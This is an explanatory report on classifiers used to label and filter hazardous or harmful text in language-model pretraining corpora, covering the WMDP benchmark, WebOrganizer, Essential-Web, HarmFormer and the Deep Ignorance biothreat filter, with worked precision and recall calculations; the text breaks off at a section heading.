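# Classifiers that label hazardous content in pretraining data

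## How a corpus is labelled and what the error rates mean

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its pretraining corpus, the text, mostly web pages, that its developers first train it on. Some of that text could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer system. A hazard classifier is a model trained to score text for such dangerous content, whereas a topic classifier labels text by subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, whether or not it is dangerous. The two are hard to separate in practice because much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a protocol for reconstructing a virus is useful to both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker.

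The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### The corpus and the reasons for labelling it

Many public corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web snapshots started in 2007. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe turning 96 of these snapshots into FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on a web corpus of 409,935,485 documents. A person reading one document a minute without a break would need about 780 years to read them all.

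Labels are informative about a model only if they describe the cleaned corpus on which its developers trained it. Several rounds of cleaning extract the text from crawled pages, drop pages in other languages and remove duplicates, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gives a small example, from a site that generates endless nonsense pages to trap AI companies' crawlers. Two crawls of 2025 had captured 36 of the site's pages, and the paper reports finding one of them among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls.

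The most obvious reason to label a corpus is to remove unwanted text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text related to biological weapons. Labelling can also increase the share of a particular kind of text. Penedo and colleagues used a classifier to select FineWeb's educational pages, which total 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of them scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb text. Labels that identify the hazardous documents in a corpus are also evidence of what a model trained on it may have learned.

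### From a definition to a threshold

Labelling starts with a written definition of the target, and small choices of wording have large effects. When Penedo and colleagues asked a large model to rate pages for educational value, they told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. A definition of hazardous text has to separate danger from subject matter. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave instructions for selecting passages on offensive hacking. A text qualifies if it contains enough procedure, detail or code for a reader to carry out an attack, but textbooks and resources that discuss hacking without such detail do not. Without that exclusion, the classifier would select texts by topic.

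Developers next need a labelled sample. Experts can read only a few thousand documents, and their time is expensive, so developers often have a large model do most of the labelling. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of those scores and kept the other 50,000 for testing. Training a small classifier to reproduce a large model's labels is called distillation. They used the small model to score every document in the corpus and put pages with a rounded score of 3 or more into the educational set.

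On the 50,000 test pages, the small model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of error, explained below) of 82%. Because the test treats Llama's scores as the truth, this figure measures how well the small model agrees with Llama. If Llama makes a mistake consistently, the small model learns it and its F1 score does not fall. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, raise the same objection to labelling by large models in general. The problem is more serious for hazard classifiers, because a general-purpose model and a virologist may well disagree about which laboratory protocols are dangerous, and only a test set labelled by experts would reveal the disagreement.

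The threshold is the score above which a document counts as flagged. Lowering it flags more target documents but also more harmless ones. Penedo and colleagues compared several thresholds by training models on the resulting data. Wang and colleagues kept the default of 0.5 to avoid tuning. O'Brien and colleagues, who cared most about missed documents (target documents that the classifier leaves unflagged), went down to 0.0105.

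These numbers are not directly comparable, because a score depends on the mix of documents in the training sample. Wang and colleagues trained on 600,000 examples, half of them positive, and *GneissWeb* (2025) describes an even split of 400,000. A classifier trained this way scores documents as if half of them were targets. Suppose its scores are accurate probabilities for that even mix. In a corpus where one document in a thousand is a target, a document that scores 0.5 then has a 0.1% chance of being a target, and a document needs a score of 0.999 to have an even chance.

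### The tools and what they cost

The simplest tool is a word list, which flags any document that contains enough of the listed terms. It runs on ordinary processors and needs very little computation. But it does not account for meaning, so "pathogen" counts toward a flag in a news story about food poisoning just as it does in a laboratory manual.

FastText, a small text-classification program, turns each word and short phrase into a list of numbers, averages these over the document and uses the result to classify it. Wang and colleagues used phrases of up to three words, so word order over longer spans is lost. The program doesn't need a graphics processor, and they estimate that processing 15 trillion tokens would take 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs.

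BERT-type encoders are neural networks that process a passage as a whole, so the representation of each word depends on the words around it. They can distinguish a recipe from a news report that uses the same vocabulary. Penedo and colleagues built their educational classifier on one of these encoders, and running it over FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100s, the Nvidia graphics processors common in AI training.

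A large model can also label documents directly if each one is put in a prompt with the definition. This method needs no training examples and works best for definitions with exceptions. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports one to two GPU hours for an average run with a prompted model, against 0.167 hours for an encoder, training included. The gap is far wider for a whole corpus. O'Brien and colleagues estimate about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token read, and each of their H100s sustained 558 trillion operations per second in training. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters would need roughly a million H100 hours to read 15 trillion tokens, which is why the large model usually labels only the sample.

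Classifiers that use more compute are not always more accurate. *GneissWeb* cites an earlier finding that fastText, trained on carefully chosen examples, beat a method that prompted a large model about every document. That comparison concerned the quality of training text, and style and vocabulary reveal a lot about quality. The result may not apply to hazards that depend on a few technical details. Developers can also use the tools in sequence. O'Brien and colleagues used a word list to clear most documents and sent only the rest to an encoder, so filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

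### Precision, recall and rare targets

Every document falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are target documents that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are the missed documents. False positives (FP) are harmless documents that it flags by mistake, and true negatives (TN) are harmless documents that it leaves alone. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Prevalence, the true share of target documents in the corpus: (TP + FN) / all documents
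- Recall, the share of target documents that the classifier flags, also called sensitivity: TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity, the share of non-target documents that it correctly leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP)
- Precision, the share of flagged documents that truly belong to the target class: TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

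If a corpus has a million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, a classifier with 98% recall and 99% specificity flags 980 of the hazardous documents and misses 20. It also flags 9,990 (1%) of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 980 of the 10,970 flagged documents are hazardous, a precision of about 9%. On a balanced test set, with as many hazardous documents as harmless ones, the same classifier would have a precision of about 99%.

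| Measure | Corpus of one million | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 50% |
| Recall | 98% | 98% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% |
| Precision | 8.9% | 99.0% |
| F1 score | 16.4% | 98.5% |

Recall and specificity each concern one class of document, so they stay the same when the proportions change. Precision and F1 mix the two classes and depend on prevalence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

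A precision or F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows the make-up of the test set. Accuracy, the share of documents that the classifier labels correctly, is even less informative when the target is rare. The classifier in the example is 99.0% accurate, but one that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

Raising precision in the example to 90% without changing recall would require a specificity of about 99.99%. At that rate, the classifier would mislabel about two of the 20,000 harmless documents in a test set, too few to measure specificity well.

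Recall is harder to check in the corpus itself. The 20 missed documents are among 989,030 unflagged ones, about one in 49,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none of them. Published recall figures therefore come from purpose-built test sets, and they apply to a corpus only to the extent that its hazardous documents resemble those in the test set.

How much a precision of 9% matters depends on what the classifier is used for. A developer who removes every flagged document loses 1% of the harmless ones, which may be acceptable, and should be more concerned about the 20 hazardous documents that remain. At the same rates, about 8,200 would remain in a corpus of 410 million documents. For someone collecting hazardous text to train on, nine in ten flagged documents would not be the kind they want. Using the number of flags as an estimate of the number of hazardous documents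 would give a figure eleven times too high, though it can be corrected if the error rates are known.

### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the work on hazard classifiers relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions, for its definitions, labels and tests. Li and colleagues, led by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI, developed it with academics and technical consultants for more than $200,000. The first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions. A month later the developers cut it to 3,668 because, according to CAIS's code page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, some cybersecurity questions were too long and some biology questions had too little dual-use potential.

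The current version has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions cover virology, the history of bioweapons, methods for rebuilding and editing viruses, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, viral vectors, and ways around controls on access. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack and focus mostly on finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The chemistry questions range from buying materials through synthesis to deployment.

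A public exam on how to make a weapon would help attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote questions that were meant to be safe to publish. The questions test proxy knowledge, which is a precursor, neighbour or component of hazardous knowledge. For instance, research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones. Experts removed questions that they judged sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export controls.

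To test whether the proxy works, Li and colleagues gave two models 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. They did this before and after unlearning, a procedure that suppresses chosen knowledge in a trained model. Both times, accuracy on the private questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two models and one subject.

A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge. A high score is weaker evidence, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan, or may just be good at exams. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. There is also little room left for scores to rise. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, lists Llama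 4 Maverick, an openly available model, at 86.4% on biology and 76.5% on chemistry.

WMDP also comes with documents for unlearning. A forget set covers knowledge a model should lack, and a retain set covers knowledge it should keep. For biology, the forget set has 24,453 scientific papers, including those from which Li and colleagues drew their questions, and the retain set has 66,360 papers on general biology. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass" and kept passages that a large model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive cybersecurity detail. The download page, CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark*, lists about 1,000 documents in the cybersecurity forget set. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

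These sets can also serve as labels for a classifier, with the forget set as the target class, but the labels mean different things in the two subjects. The cybersecurity passages had to contain usable detail. The biology papers went into the forget set because they were linked to the exam, and the makers used keywords to keep the same topics out of the retain set. A classifier trained on the two biology sets can therefore score well by separating virology from the rest of biology, which is topic classification. Li and colleagues saw a related effect in their unlearning experiments, where they used general Wikipedia text instead of the biology retain set. One model's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, below chance, while its college biology score hardly changed.

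## Labelling the whole web: WebOrganizer, Essential-Web and HarmFormer

The WMDP biology sets divide text largely by subject. In 2025, WebOrganizer and Essential-Web did the same for far larger collections, labelling web pages with topics such as health or software. HarmFormer, a Microsoft classifier from the same year, flags harmful pages, but its definition of harm comes from content moderation (the removal of abusive or illegal material from websites) and leaves out weapons. All three were made by distillation, so they also show how errors build up between an expert, a large model and a small one.

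### Two topic taxonomies

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, which gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The format is the kind of page, such as a news article, a tutorial or a piece of academic writing. The developers drew up the lists from existing web directories and advertising categories, had a large model sort sample pages, and revised the definitions after reviewing the results. To keep the list short enough for a person to take in, they merged rare topics into broader ones. For example, mathematics is part of Science & Technology, and mining, farming and manufacturing all fall under Industrial.

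None of the 24 topics is about weapons or computer security. By the definitions, biology and chemistry belong to Science & Technology, medicine to Health, and industrial chemicals to Industrial. Pages on hacking would probably be split among Software, Software Development, and Crime & Law. Each page gets only its most prominent topic, so a report of a poisoning trial counts as Crime & Law even if it describes how the killer made the poison.

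*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) uses a much finer scheme. It describes a corpus released by the company Essential AI, with 23.6 billion documents, each labelled in 12 categories. Three categories hold a subject code from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey library system. Each digit narrows the subject, so 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. The other nine categories describe the type of page, the kind of knowledge and mental effort involved, the depth of reasoning, the education a reader needs, technical correctness, and faults from text extraction. A document can have two labels in a category if both fit.

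The two projects distilled their classifiers from different large models.

| | WebOrganizer | Essential-Web v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 24 topics and 24 formats | 12 categories, including a three-level subject code |
| Large model | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Pages labelled by the large model | 100,000 | 104.6 million |
| Size of the small model | 140 million parameters | 500 million parameters |
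| Corpus labelled by the small model | 200 billion tokens | 24 trillion tokens |

Essential AI's small model runs about 50 times faster than the large one, but labelling the corpus still took about a week on 512 GPUs.

### Agreement with the annotator

Wettig and colleagues gave Llama the address and text of each page and the 24 definitions, shuffled each time. Llama answered with a letter from A to X, and the probabilities it assigned to the letters indicate its confidence. The small model learned to reproduce those probabilities, first from a million pages labelled by a smaller version of Llama and then from 80,000 labelled by the largest version.

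On validation pages, the small model chose the same topic as Llama 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. These figures exclude pages on which Llama's confidence was below 75%, which made up 14% of the pages for topics and 21% for formats. With those pages included, agreement on topics must be between about 80%, if the models disagreed on all of them, and 94%, if they agreed on all of them. When the developers changed the order of the categories and examples, Llama chose the same topic as before on 98% of its high-confidence pages.

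Hojel and colleagues compared their labels with those of two other large models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random documents. They measured agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each annotator could give up to two labels, and one shared label counted as agreement, which is a generous rule. Averaged over the 12 categories, kappa was 0.71 for the small model and 0.74 for Qwen, the large model it learned from.

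The small model's agreement on subject codes fell as the codes became finer, from 0.88 at the first digit to 0.81 at the second and 0.63 at the third. A field as narrow as virology would need a code of three or more digits. Labels for hazardous knowledge have to be narrower still, because they must distinguish between documents within virology.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is, much as precision does. When labelling the reader's educational level, the small model agreed with the reference models slightly more often than Qwen did (98% compared with 96%), but its kappa was lower (0.79 compared with 0.88). This is because its chance agreement was higher (91% compared with 72%), which left less room to do better than chance.

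The reference labels came from models, so Hojel and colleagues also asked six people to label 1,150 documents in four of the categories. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people, 0.48 to 0.74 between these people and two large models, and 0.81 between the two models. Hojel and colleagues take this as support for using models as the reference. The results suggest that the models' labels are close to a typical person's, but models trained on similar text may also share mistakes. The test provides little evidence about hazard labels, for which the relevant comparison is with specialists.

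Hojel and colleagues also measured recall for computing and mathematics. They picked websites almost entirely about one subject, such as programming forums, and counted how many of those sites' pages the labels recovered from 102.6 million new documents. The computer science and software codes recovered 97.1% of the programming pages while selecting 7.6% of all documents. The mathematics code recovered 97.6% of the mathematics pages while selecting 0.5% of all documents. Recall is probably lower for pages on mixed sites, where the surrounding material gives fewer clues to the subject.

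A simple fastText classifier trained as a baseline recovered only 25% of the programming pages in an earlier sample, probably because its positive examples were documentation for software packages, while most of the chosen sites are question-and-answer forums. A hazard classifier trained only on scientific papers could miss forum posts for the same reason.

### What topic labels can find

Topic labels can collect nearly everything on a broad subject. To gather medical text, Hojel and colleagues selected documents with two scientific subject codes, at least one of them medicine, and added conditions on page type, reasoning and technical correctness. The query returned 235 million documents, about 1% of the corpus, containing 433 billion tokens. TheBlueScrubs, a medical corpus that other researchers built with a dedicated classifier, has 24 billion tokens. The paper has no query for computer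 security, but the codes for computer science and software should cover most of it, along with the rest of computing.

The labels do not show which of those pages are dangerous. Combining labels helps a little. A filter for biology documents that describe procedures, require graduate-level knowledge and are technically correct would exclude news stories and school textbooks. But a protocol for making a vaccine and one for making a virus more transmissible could have identical labels in all 12 categories.

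A topic label used as a hazard classifier would therefore have high recall and very low precision. Suppose one document in a thousand is hazardous and all the hazardous ones are about computing. The computing codes select 7.6% of the corpus, so at most 1.3% of the selected documents would be hazardous.

The labels could still make a more careful search practical. At the rate used earlier for a model with 70 billion parameters, reading the 433 billion medical tokens would take about 30,000 H100 hours, compared with a million for 15 trillion tokens. But the search would miss any hazardous document that the topic labels had missed, however good the large model was.

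Topic labels can also show how other kinds of filtering change a corpus. Wettig and colleagues labelled the text that Penedo and colleagues' educational classifier selects. Science & Technology rose from 4.1% of the corpus to 15.8%, Health from 6.5% to 14.3%, and academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%. A developer who selects for educational value therefore trains on a much higher share of the subjects in which hazardous biology and chemistry occur, though these labels don't measure how much of that text is hazardous.

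Another result suggests that hazard needs its own definition. Wettig and colleagues used a standard algorithm to group pages by the similarity of their text, without predefined categories. They then compared the groups with their own labels for topic and format (what kind of page it is). On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the groups matched topics at 0.46 and formats at only 0.13. Whether a page is dangerous depends partly on its format, so grouping by similarity seems unlikely to isolate dangerous pages.

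Neither project was meant to find hazards. Wettig and colleagues wanted to know which mixture of topics and formats produces the best models, and their chosen mixture raised a small model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) instead uses the labels to balance its sample, applying WebOrganizer to passages from about 15 million documents so that common topics such as news don't dominate.

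### Safe, topical and toxic pages

HarmFormer's labels concern what a page does with its subject. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) define five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each of them, a page is safe, topical or toxic:

- A safe page has nothing to do with the harm.
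- A topical page discusses the harm neutrally or tries to prevent it, like a history of riots or a clinical guideline on eating disorders.
- A toxic page promotes the harm or helps people to commit it, like a guide to buying drugs on the dark web.

Many older tools label text only as safe or toxic. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a medical article on preventing suicide, which such a tool may flag because it contains the term "self-harm". The topical class lets a developer remove toxic pages while keeping articles like this one.

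None of the five harms covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Hacking falls under illegal activities, together with smuggling, fraud and the drug trade. Mendu and colleagues separate topical from toxic text mainly by intent, whereas Li and colleagues judged hacking text by its usable detail. Ethical hacking tutorials are topical under Mendu and colleagues' definitions, although they may contain the same commands as a criminal's guide. A research paper on rebuilding a dangerous virus would probably be safe or topical, however detailed its methods.

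Other toxicity filters have the same gap. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual language model, describes classifiers for nine languages. Most of their training labels cover bias based on race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, or ability. The remaining category is violence and abuse. The developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, regardless of how much toxic text there was.

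Having a good toxicity filter therefore doesn't indicate how much weapons-relevant text remains in a corpus. Toxic and weapons-relevant text may also affect models differently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can reliably keep scientific knowledge out of a model, but note that other researchers have had less success using it to prevent toxic behaviour.

### Testing the prompt against experts

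Mendu and colleagues put their definitions into a GPT-4o prompt called the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP). To find enough toxic pages for a test set, they ran a broader prompt over a million random pages from Common Crawl and kept about 50,000 that had any connection to the five harms. From these they chose pages on a range of topics, then added some unrelated pages to make a test set of 491.

Two in-house experts, each with more than five years of experience with such material, labelled the pages independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. That is good for a task of this kind, but even specialists with written guidelines disagreed on a fair number of pages.

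TTP had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages when measured against the experts' labels, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring abusive comments. TTP's figures may be somewhat too high, because Mendu and colleagues describe refining the prompt to improve its results on this set. Some of the figures are also based on very few pages. The set has only 12 toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, so each one changes the recall for that harm by about eight percentage points.

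With the same prompt, recall fell to 0.55 for Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 for Gemma 2 27B. The labels therefore depend on the model as well as the written definition, and a developer who switches models has to test the prompt again.

### How much toxic text the prompt found

Mendu and colleagues ran TTP on three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, FineWeb and C4 (an older cleaned version of Common Crawl). The table gives the share of pages with each label.

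| Source | Toxic, any harm | Topical, any harm | Toxic, illegal activities | Topical, illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 2.4% |

The share of topical text is about three times as high in FineWeb as in Common Crawl, but the share of toxic text is nearly the same. Mendu and colleagues attribute the difference in topical text to the cleaning process, which removes many shopping pages and so leaves a higher share of news, health and law. Distinguishing topical from toxic text therefore matters most in cleaned corpora. A filter that could not do so would remove up to 14.5% of FineWeb's pages instead of 3.9%.

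Hacking accounts for about a third of the toxic pages under illegal activities, or roughly 0.3% of all pages. This is the closest of these figures to an estimate of hazardous cyber text, but it is a loose one because it can include pages that promote hacking without explaining how to do it, and it excludes detailed tutorials with a legitimate purpose. Corpora built specifically for cybersecurity training use different rules.

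The test on the 491 pages cannot be used to correct these shares, because most of those pages concerned one of the harms, which made them harder to classify than average web pages. If no page in the set is toxic under two harms, 167 pages are toxic and 324 are not. TTP's recall of 0.79 and precision of 0.87 then imply that it flagged about 132 of the toxic pages and 20 of the others, a false positive rate of 6%. On ordinary web pages, TTP flagged only 2 to 4% in total, so its false positive rate there must be lower. Correcting the shares would require experts to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged pages.

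### From the prompt to HarmFormer

Mendu and colleagues then distilled TTP's labels into a small model. They selected pages from the three million, leaving out most of the safe ones, and report using about 253,000 for training and 14,000 each for development and testing. (These numbers add up to more than the 258,000 pages that they say they selected.)

HarmFormer is based on Longformer, an encoder designed for long documents, and has 149 million parameters. It has a separate output for each harm, which classifies the page as safe, topical or toxic. It reads up to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, while WebOrganizer's classifier can read 8,192. Doubling HarmFormer's limit from 512 tokens raised its F1 score from 0.83 to 0.85, so some of the evidence lay beyond the first 512 tokens.

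The table below scores TTP against the experts' labels and HarmFormer against TTP's labels. The last column is the product of the two recall figures.

| Toxic pages | TTP precision | TTP recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall | Product of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
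| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Any harm | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Both classifiers do best on sexual content, which has a distinctive vocabulary, and have more trouble when the label depends on the writer's purpose. Mendu and colleagues trace many of the errors to news reports. An article that quotes a politician's hateful remarks contains the same words as a page that endorses them, but it is not toxic under the definitions. TTP often confuses the two, which lowers its scores on hate and violence. Most of HarmFormer's false positives are also reports of this kind, which Mendu and colleagues attribute partly to the labels it learned from.

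### How the errors compound

HarmFormer's published recall of 0.81 measures agreement with TTP, which misses about a fifth of the toxic pages. Of 1,000 pages that experts would call toxic, TTP flags 790. If HarmFormer's errors are independent of TTP's, it flags 81% of those 790, or 640. Its recall against the experts would be about 0.64, and it would miss 360 toxic pages instead of the 190 implied by the published figure. Under the same assumption, precision would fall from 0.88 to about 0.77 and the F1 score from 0.85 to about 0.70.

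The estimate of 0.64 assumes independence, but the published figures limit how far off it can be. With a precision of 0.87, TTP flags about 908 pages, including 118 that the experts would not call toxic. HarmFormer flags 81% of the 908, or about 735, plus roughly 100 that TTP does not flag. In the worst case, all 173 pages that TTP flags and HarmFormer misses are toxic, and none of the extra 100 are, which gives a recall of 0.62. In the best case, every page that HarmFormer flags is toxic, and recall is 0.84. This calculation assumes that the two test sets have the same mix of pages, which is only roughly true.

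A small model can correct some of its teacher's mistakes. If a large model sometimes mislabels pages at random, a small model trained on many of its labels mostly learns the underlying pattern. Something like this may have happened in Essential-Web. On a set of 871 mostly scientific documents, Qwen's labels for technical correctness agreed with the reference models 77% of the time, and those of the small model trained on Qwen's labels agreed 94% of the time. The small model still learns its teacher's consistent errors, such as treating news reports as toxic.

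Mendu and colleagues also tested HarmFormer directly, alongside TTP, on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had released with its own moderation labels. TTP's recall was 0.91 and HarmFormer's was 0.84. If their errors were independent, HarmFormer's expected recall would have been 0.74 (0.91 times 0.81), so it found more harmful texts than that assumption predicts. Its precision was lower than TTP's, at 0.64 compared with 0.72. These texts are sentences, not web pages, and they cover only sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Running HarmFormer on the 491 pages that the experts labelled would be a better check, but the paper gives results on those pages only for TTP and Perspective API.

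The combined figures for single harms can be much worse than the published ones. HarmFormer's precision on self-inflicted harm is 0.88, but TTP's is only 0.59. If the errors are independent, the experts would consider only a little over half of the pages that HarmFormer flags for this harm toxic. For illegal activities, which includes hacking, the combined recall would be about 0.58.

Some developers add another round of distillation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes sorting a pool of eight trillion tokens by WebOrganizer's topics. To save time, the developers trained a fastText model to reproduce the labels of WebOrganizer's classifier, which had learned from Llama. Errors in broad topic labels matter little there because the aim was to balance the training mixture. A hazard classifier built the same way would need its own test on pages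 labelled by experts.

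## Deep Ignorance: a word list and a classifier for biothreat text

HarmFormer has no category for biological weapons, and subject codes cannot separate dangerous biology from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter specifically for biological threats to test whether removing a subject from the training text keeps a model ignorant of it. They worked at EleutherAI (a research group that trains and releases open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, came out in August 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Several AI companies had by then mentioned filtering hazardous text from their training data, but none had explained in any detail what they removed, how, or how much.

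The filter first picks out documents with a word list, then scores only those with a BERT-type encoder. It targets the proxy knowledge in WMDP's biology questions, so a document counts as a target if it resembles the papers in WMDP's biology forget set.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered two datasets. The pretraining dataset has 410 million pages from DCLM, an English-language web corpus. The second dataset has 89 million documents, which they used for annealing, a short second phase of training on higher-quality text. By tokens, half of the annealing data is more text from DCLM, and nearly all the rest is scientific papers, instruction-following exercises, Wikipedia articles and forum answers.

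### From 15,231 papers to 6,178 terms

O'Brien and colleagues used 15,231 papers from the forget set as training data and held back 4,888 for validation and testing. They used Llama 3.3 70B to search each training paper for specialised terms that rarely occur outside scientific writing. They prompted it to leave out words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus". In a second pass, they used Llama to classify each term, on its own, as relevant to biological risk or not.

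In the last check, O'Brien and colleagues compared how often each term occurred in the forget papers and in general biology papers. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the forget papers, a threshold they chose by trying several values on the validation set. The general papers in the training data outnumber the forget papers by more than three to one, so a term equally common in both would have a little over 20% of its occurrences in the forget papers. A term right at the threshold is more than twice as common in forget papers as in general ones, but it still appears in 60 general papers for every 40 forget papers.

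The final list has 6,178 terms. The paper prints a random sample of 100, many of which are names of viruses, viral genes and cell lines. Others are common biology terms, such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "taq dna polymerase", a widely used enzyme for copying DNA. The list also includes "coronaviruses", although the prompt excluded "coronavirus".

A document moves on to the second stage if it contains at least two of the terms. Requiring two matches prevents a document from qualifying on a single stray match, but the rule ignores length, so a long document is more likely to qualify than a short one on the same subject. In the pretraining corpus, 8.42% of documents qualified, or about 34.5 million.

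### Training data for the classifier

To sort these documents, O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, an encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once. WMDP's forget set and retain set supplied ready-made examples of target and non-target text, but both consist of scientific papers. The same knowledge may appear on the web in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam question. A classifier trained only on papers might not recognise it there, just as Essential-Web's fastText baseline missed most forum pages.

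O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a Llama model rewrite every forget paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. The prompts for the lecture and the article asked the model to keep all technical terms and figures and add explanations. The exam was meant to test facts that a reader would be unlikely to find elsewhere. All versions of a paper went into the same part of the data, so the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of a paper it had been trained on.

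The model also rewrote a sample of the general biology papers. Without these rewrites, every lecture and exam in the training data would have been a target document, and the classifier could have learned to flag those formats. Some of this problem remains, because 71% of the rewrites are target documents, compared with 21% of the originals.

Two more sources made the classifier's training data resemble a real corpus. O'Brien and colleagues added non-target documents from outside biology, including WMDP's forget set for cybersecurity, so the classifier learned not to flag text about hacking. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 DCLM pages that the word list had flagged. They withheld the list of dangerous categories in Llama's prompt, but the rest of the prompt instructed it to count borderline text as a target and to lean toward doing the same for technical text about COVID. Even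 so, Llama put only 11.4% of the flagged pages in the target class.

| Training documents | Target | Non-target |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and other documents from the WMDP sets | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites as lectures, exams and articles | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

About two thirds of the target documents are machine-written, and only one in ten is a real web page. Since most of the rewrites keep the papers' vocabulary, they expose the classifier to new formats more than new wording. A hobbyist's post describing a laboratory technique in plain language would resemble few of these examples.

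### The word list's error rates

O'Brien and colleagues set aside a test set from the same sources and scored the word list on it with and without the web pages. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| | Without web pages | With web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Non-target documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |
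| False positive rate | 53% | 69% |

With the web pages included, the list flagged about 10,616 of the 10,809 target documents, a recall of 98.21%. These make up 44.02% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 24,115 documents in total. The other roughly 13,500 were false positives. They make up 69% of the 19,521 non-target documents, so the list has a specificity of only 31% on this test set.

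The same calculation without the web pages gives about 6,860 false positives, so the web pages added about 6,640. The test set contains 6,637 web pages that Llama had labelled as non-target, and the word list must have flagged essentially all of them. This is expected, because O'Brien and colleagues had picked those pages from the list's hits.

The second column is therefore a poor measure of how the list handles web text, because every non-target page added to the test was certain to be a false positive and every target page a true positive. This lowered precision and slightly raised recall.

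The evidence for 98% recall comes entirely from forget papers and their rewrites. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filter probably catches the vast majority of proxy documents. This is reasonable for documents that use the papers' technical terms, since the word list came from papers in the same collection, but the test provides little evidence about documents that don't use those terms.

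### Why the list flagged only 8.42% of the corpus

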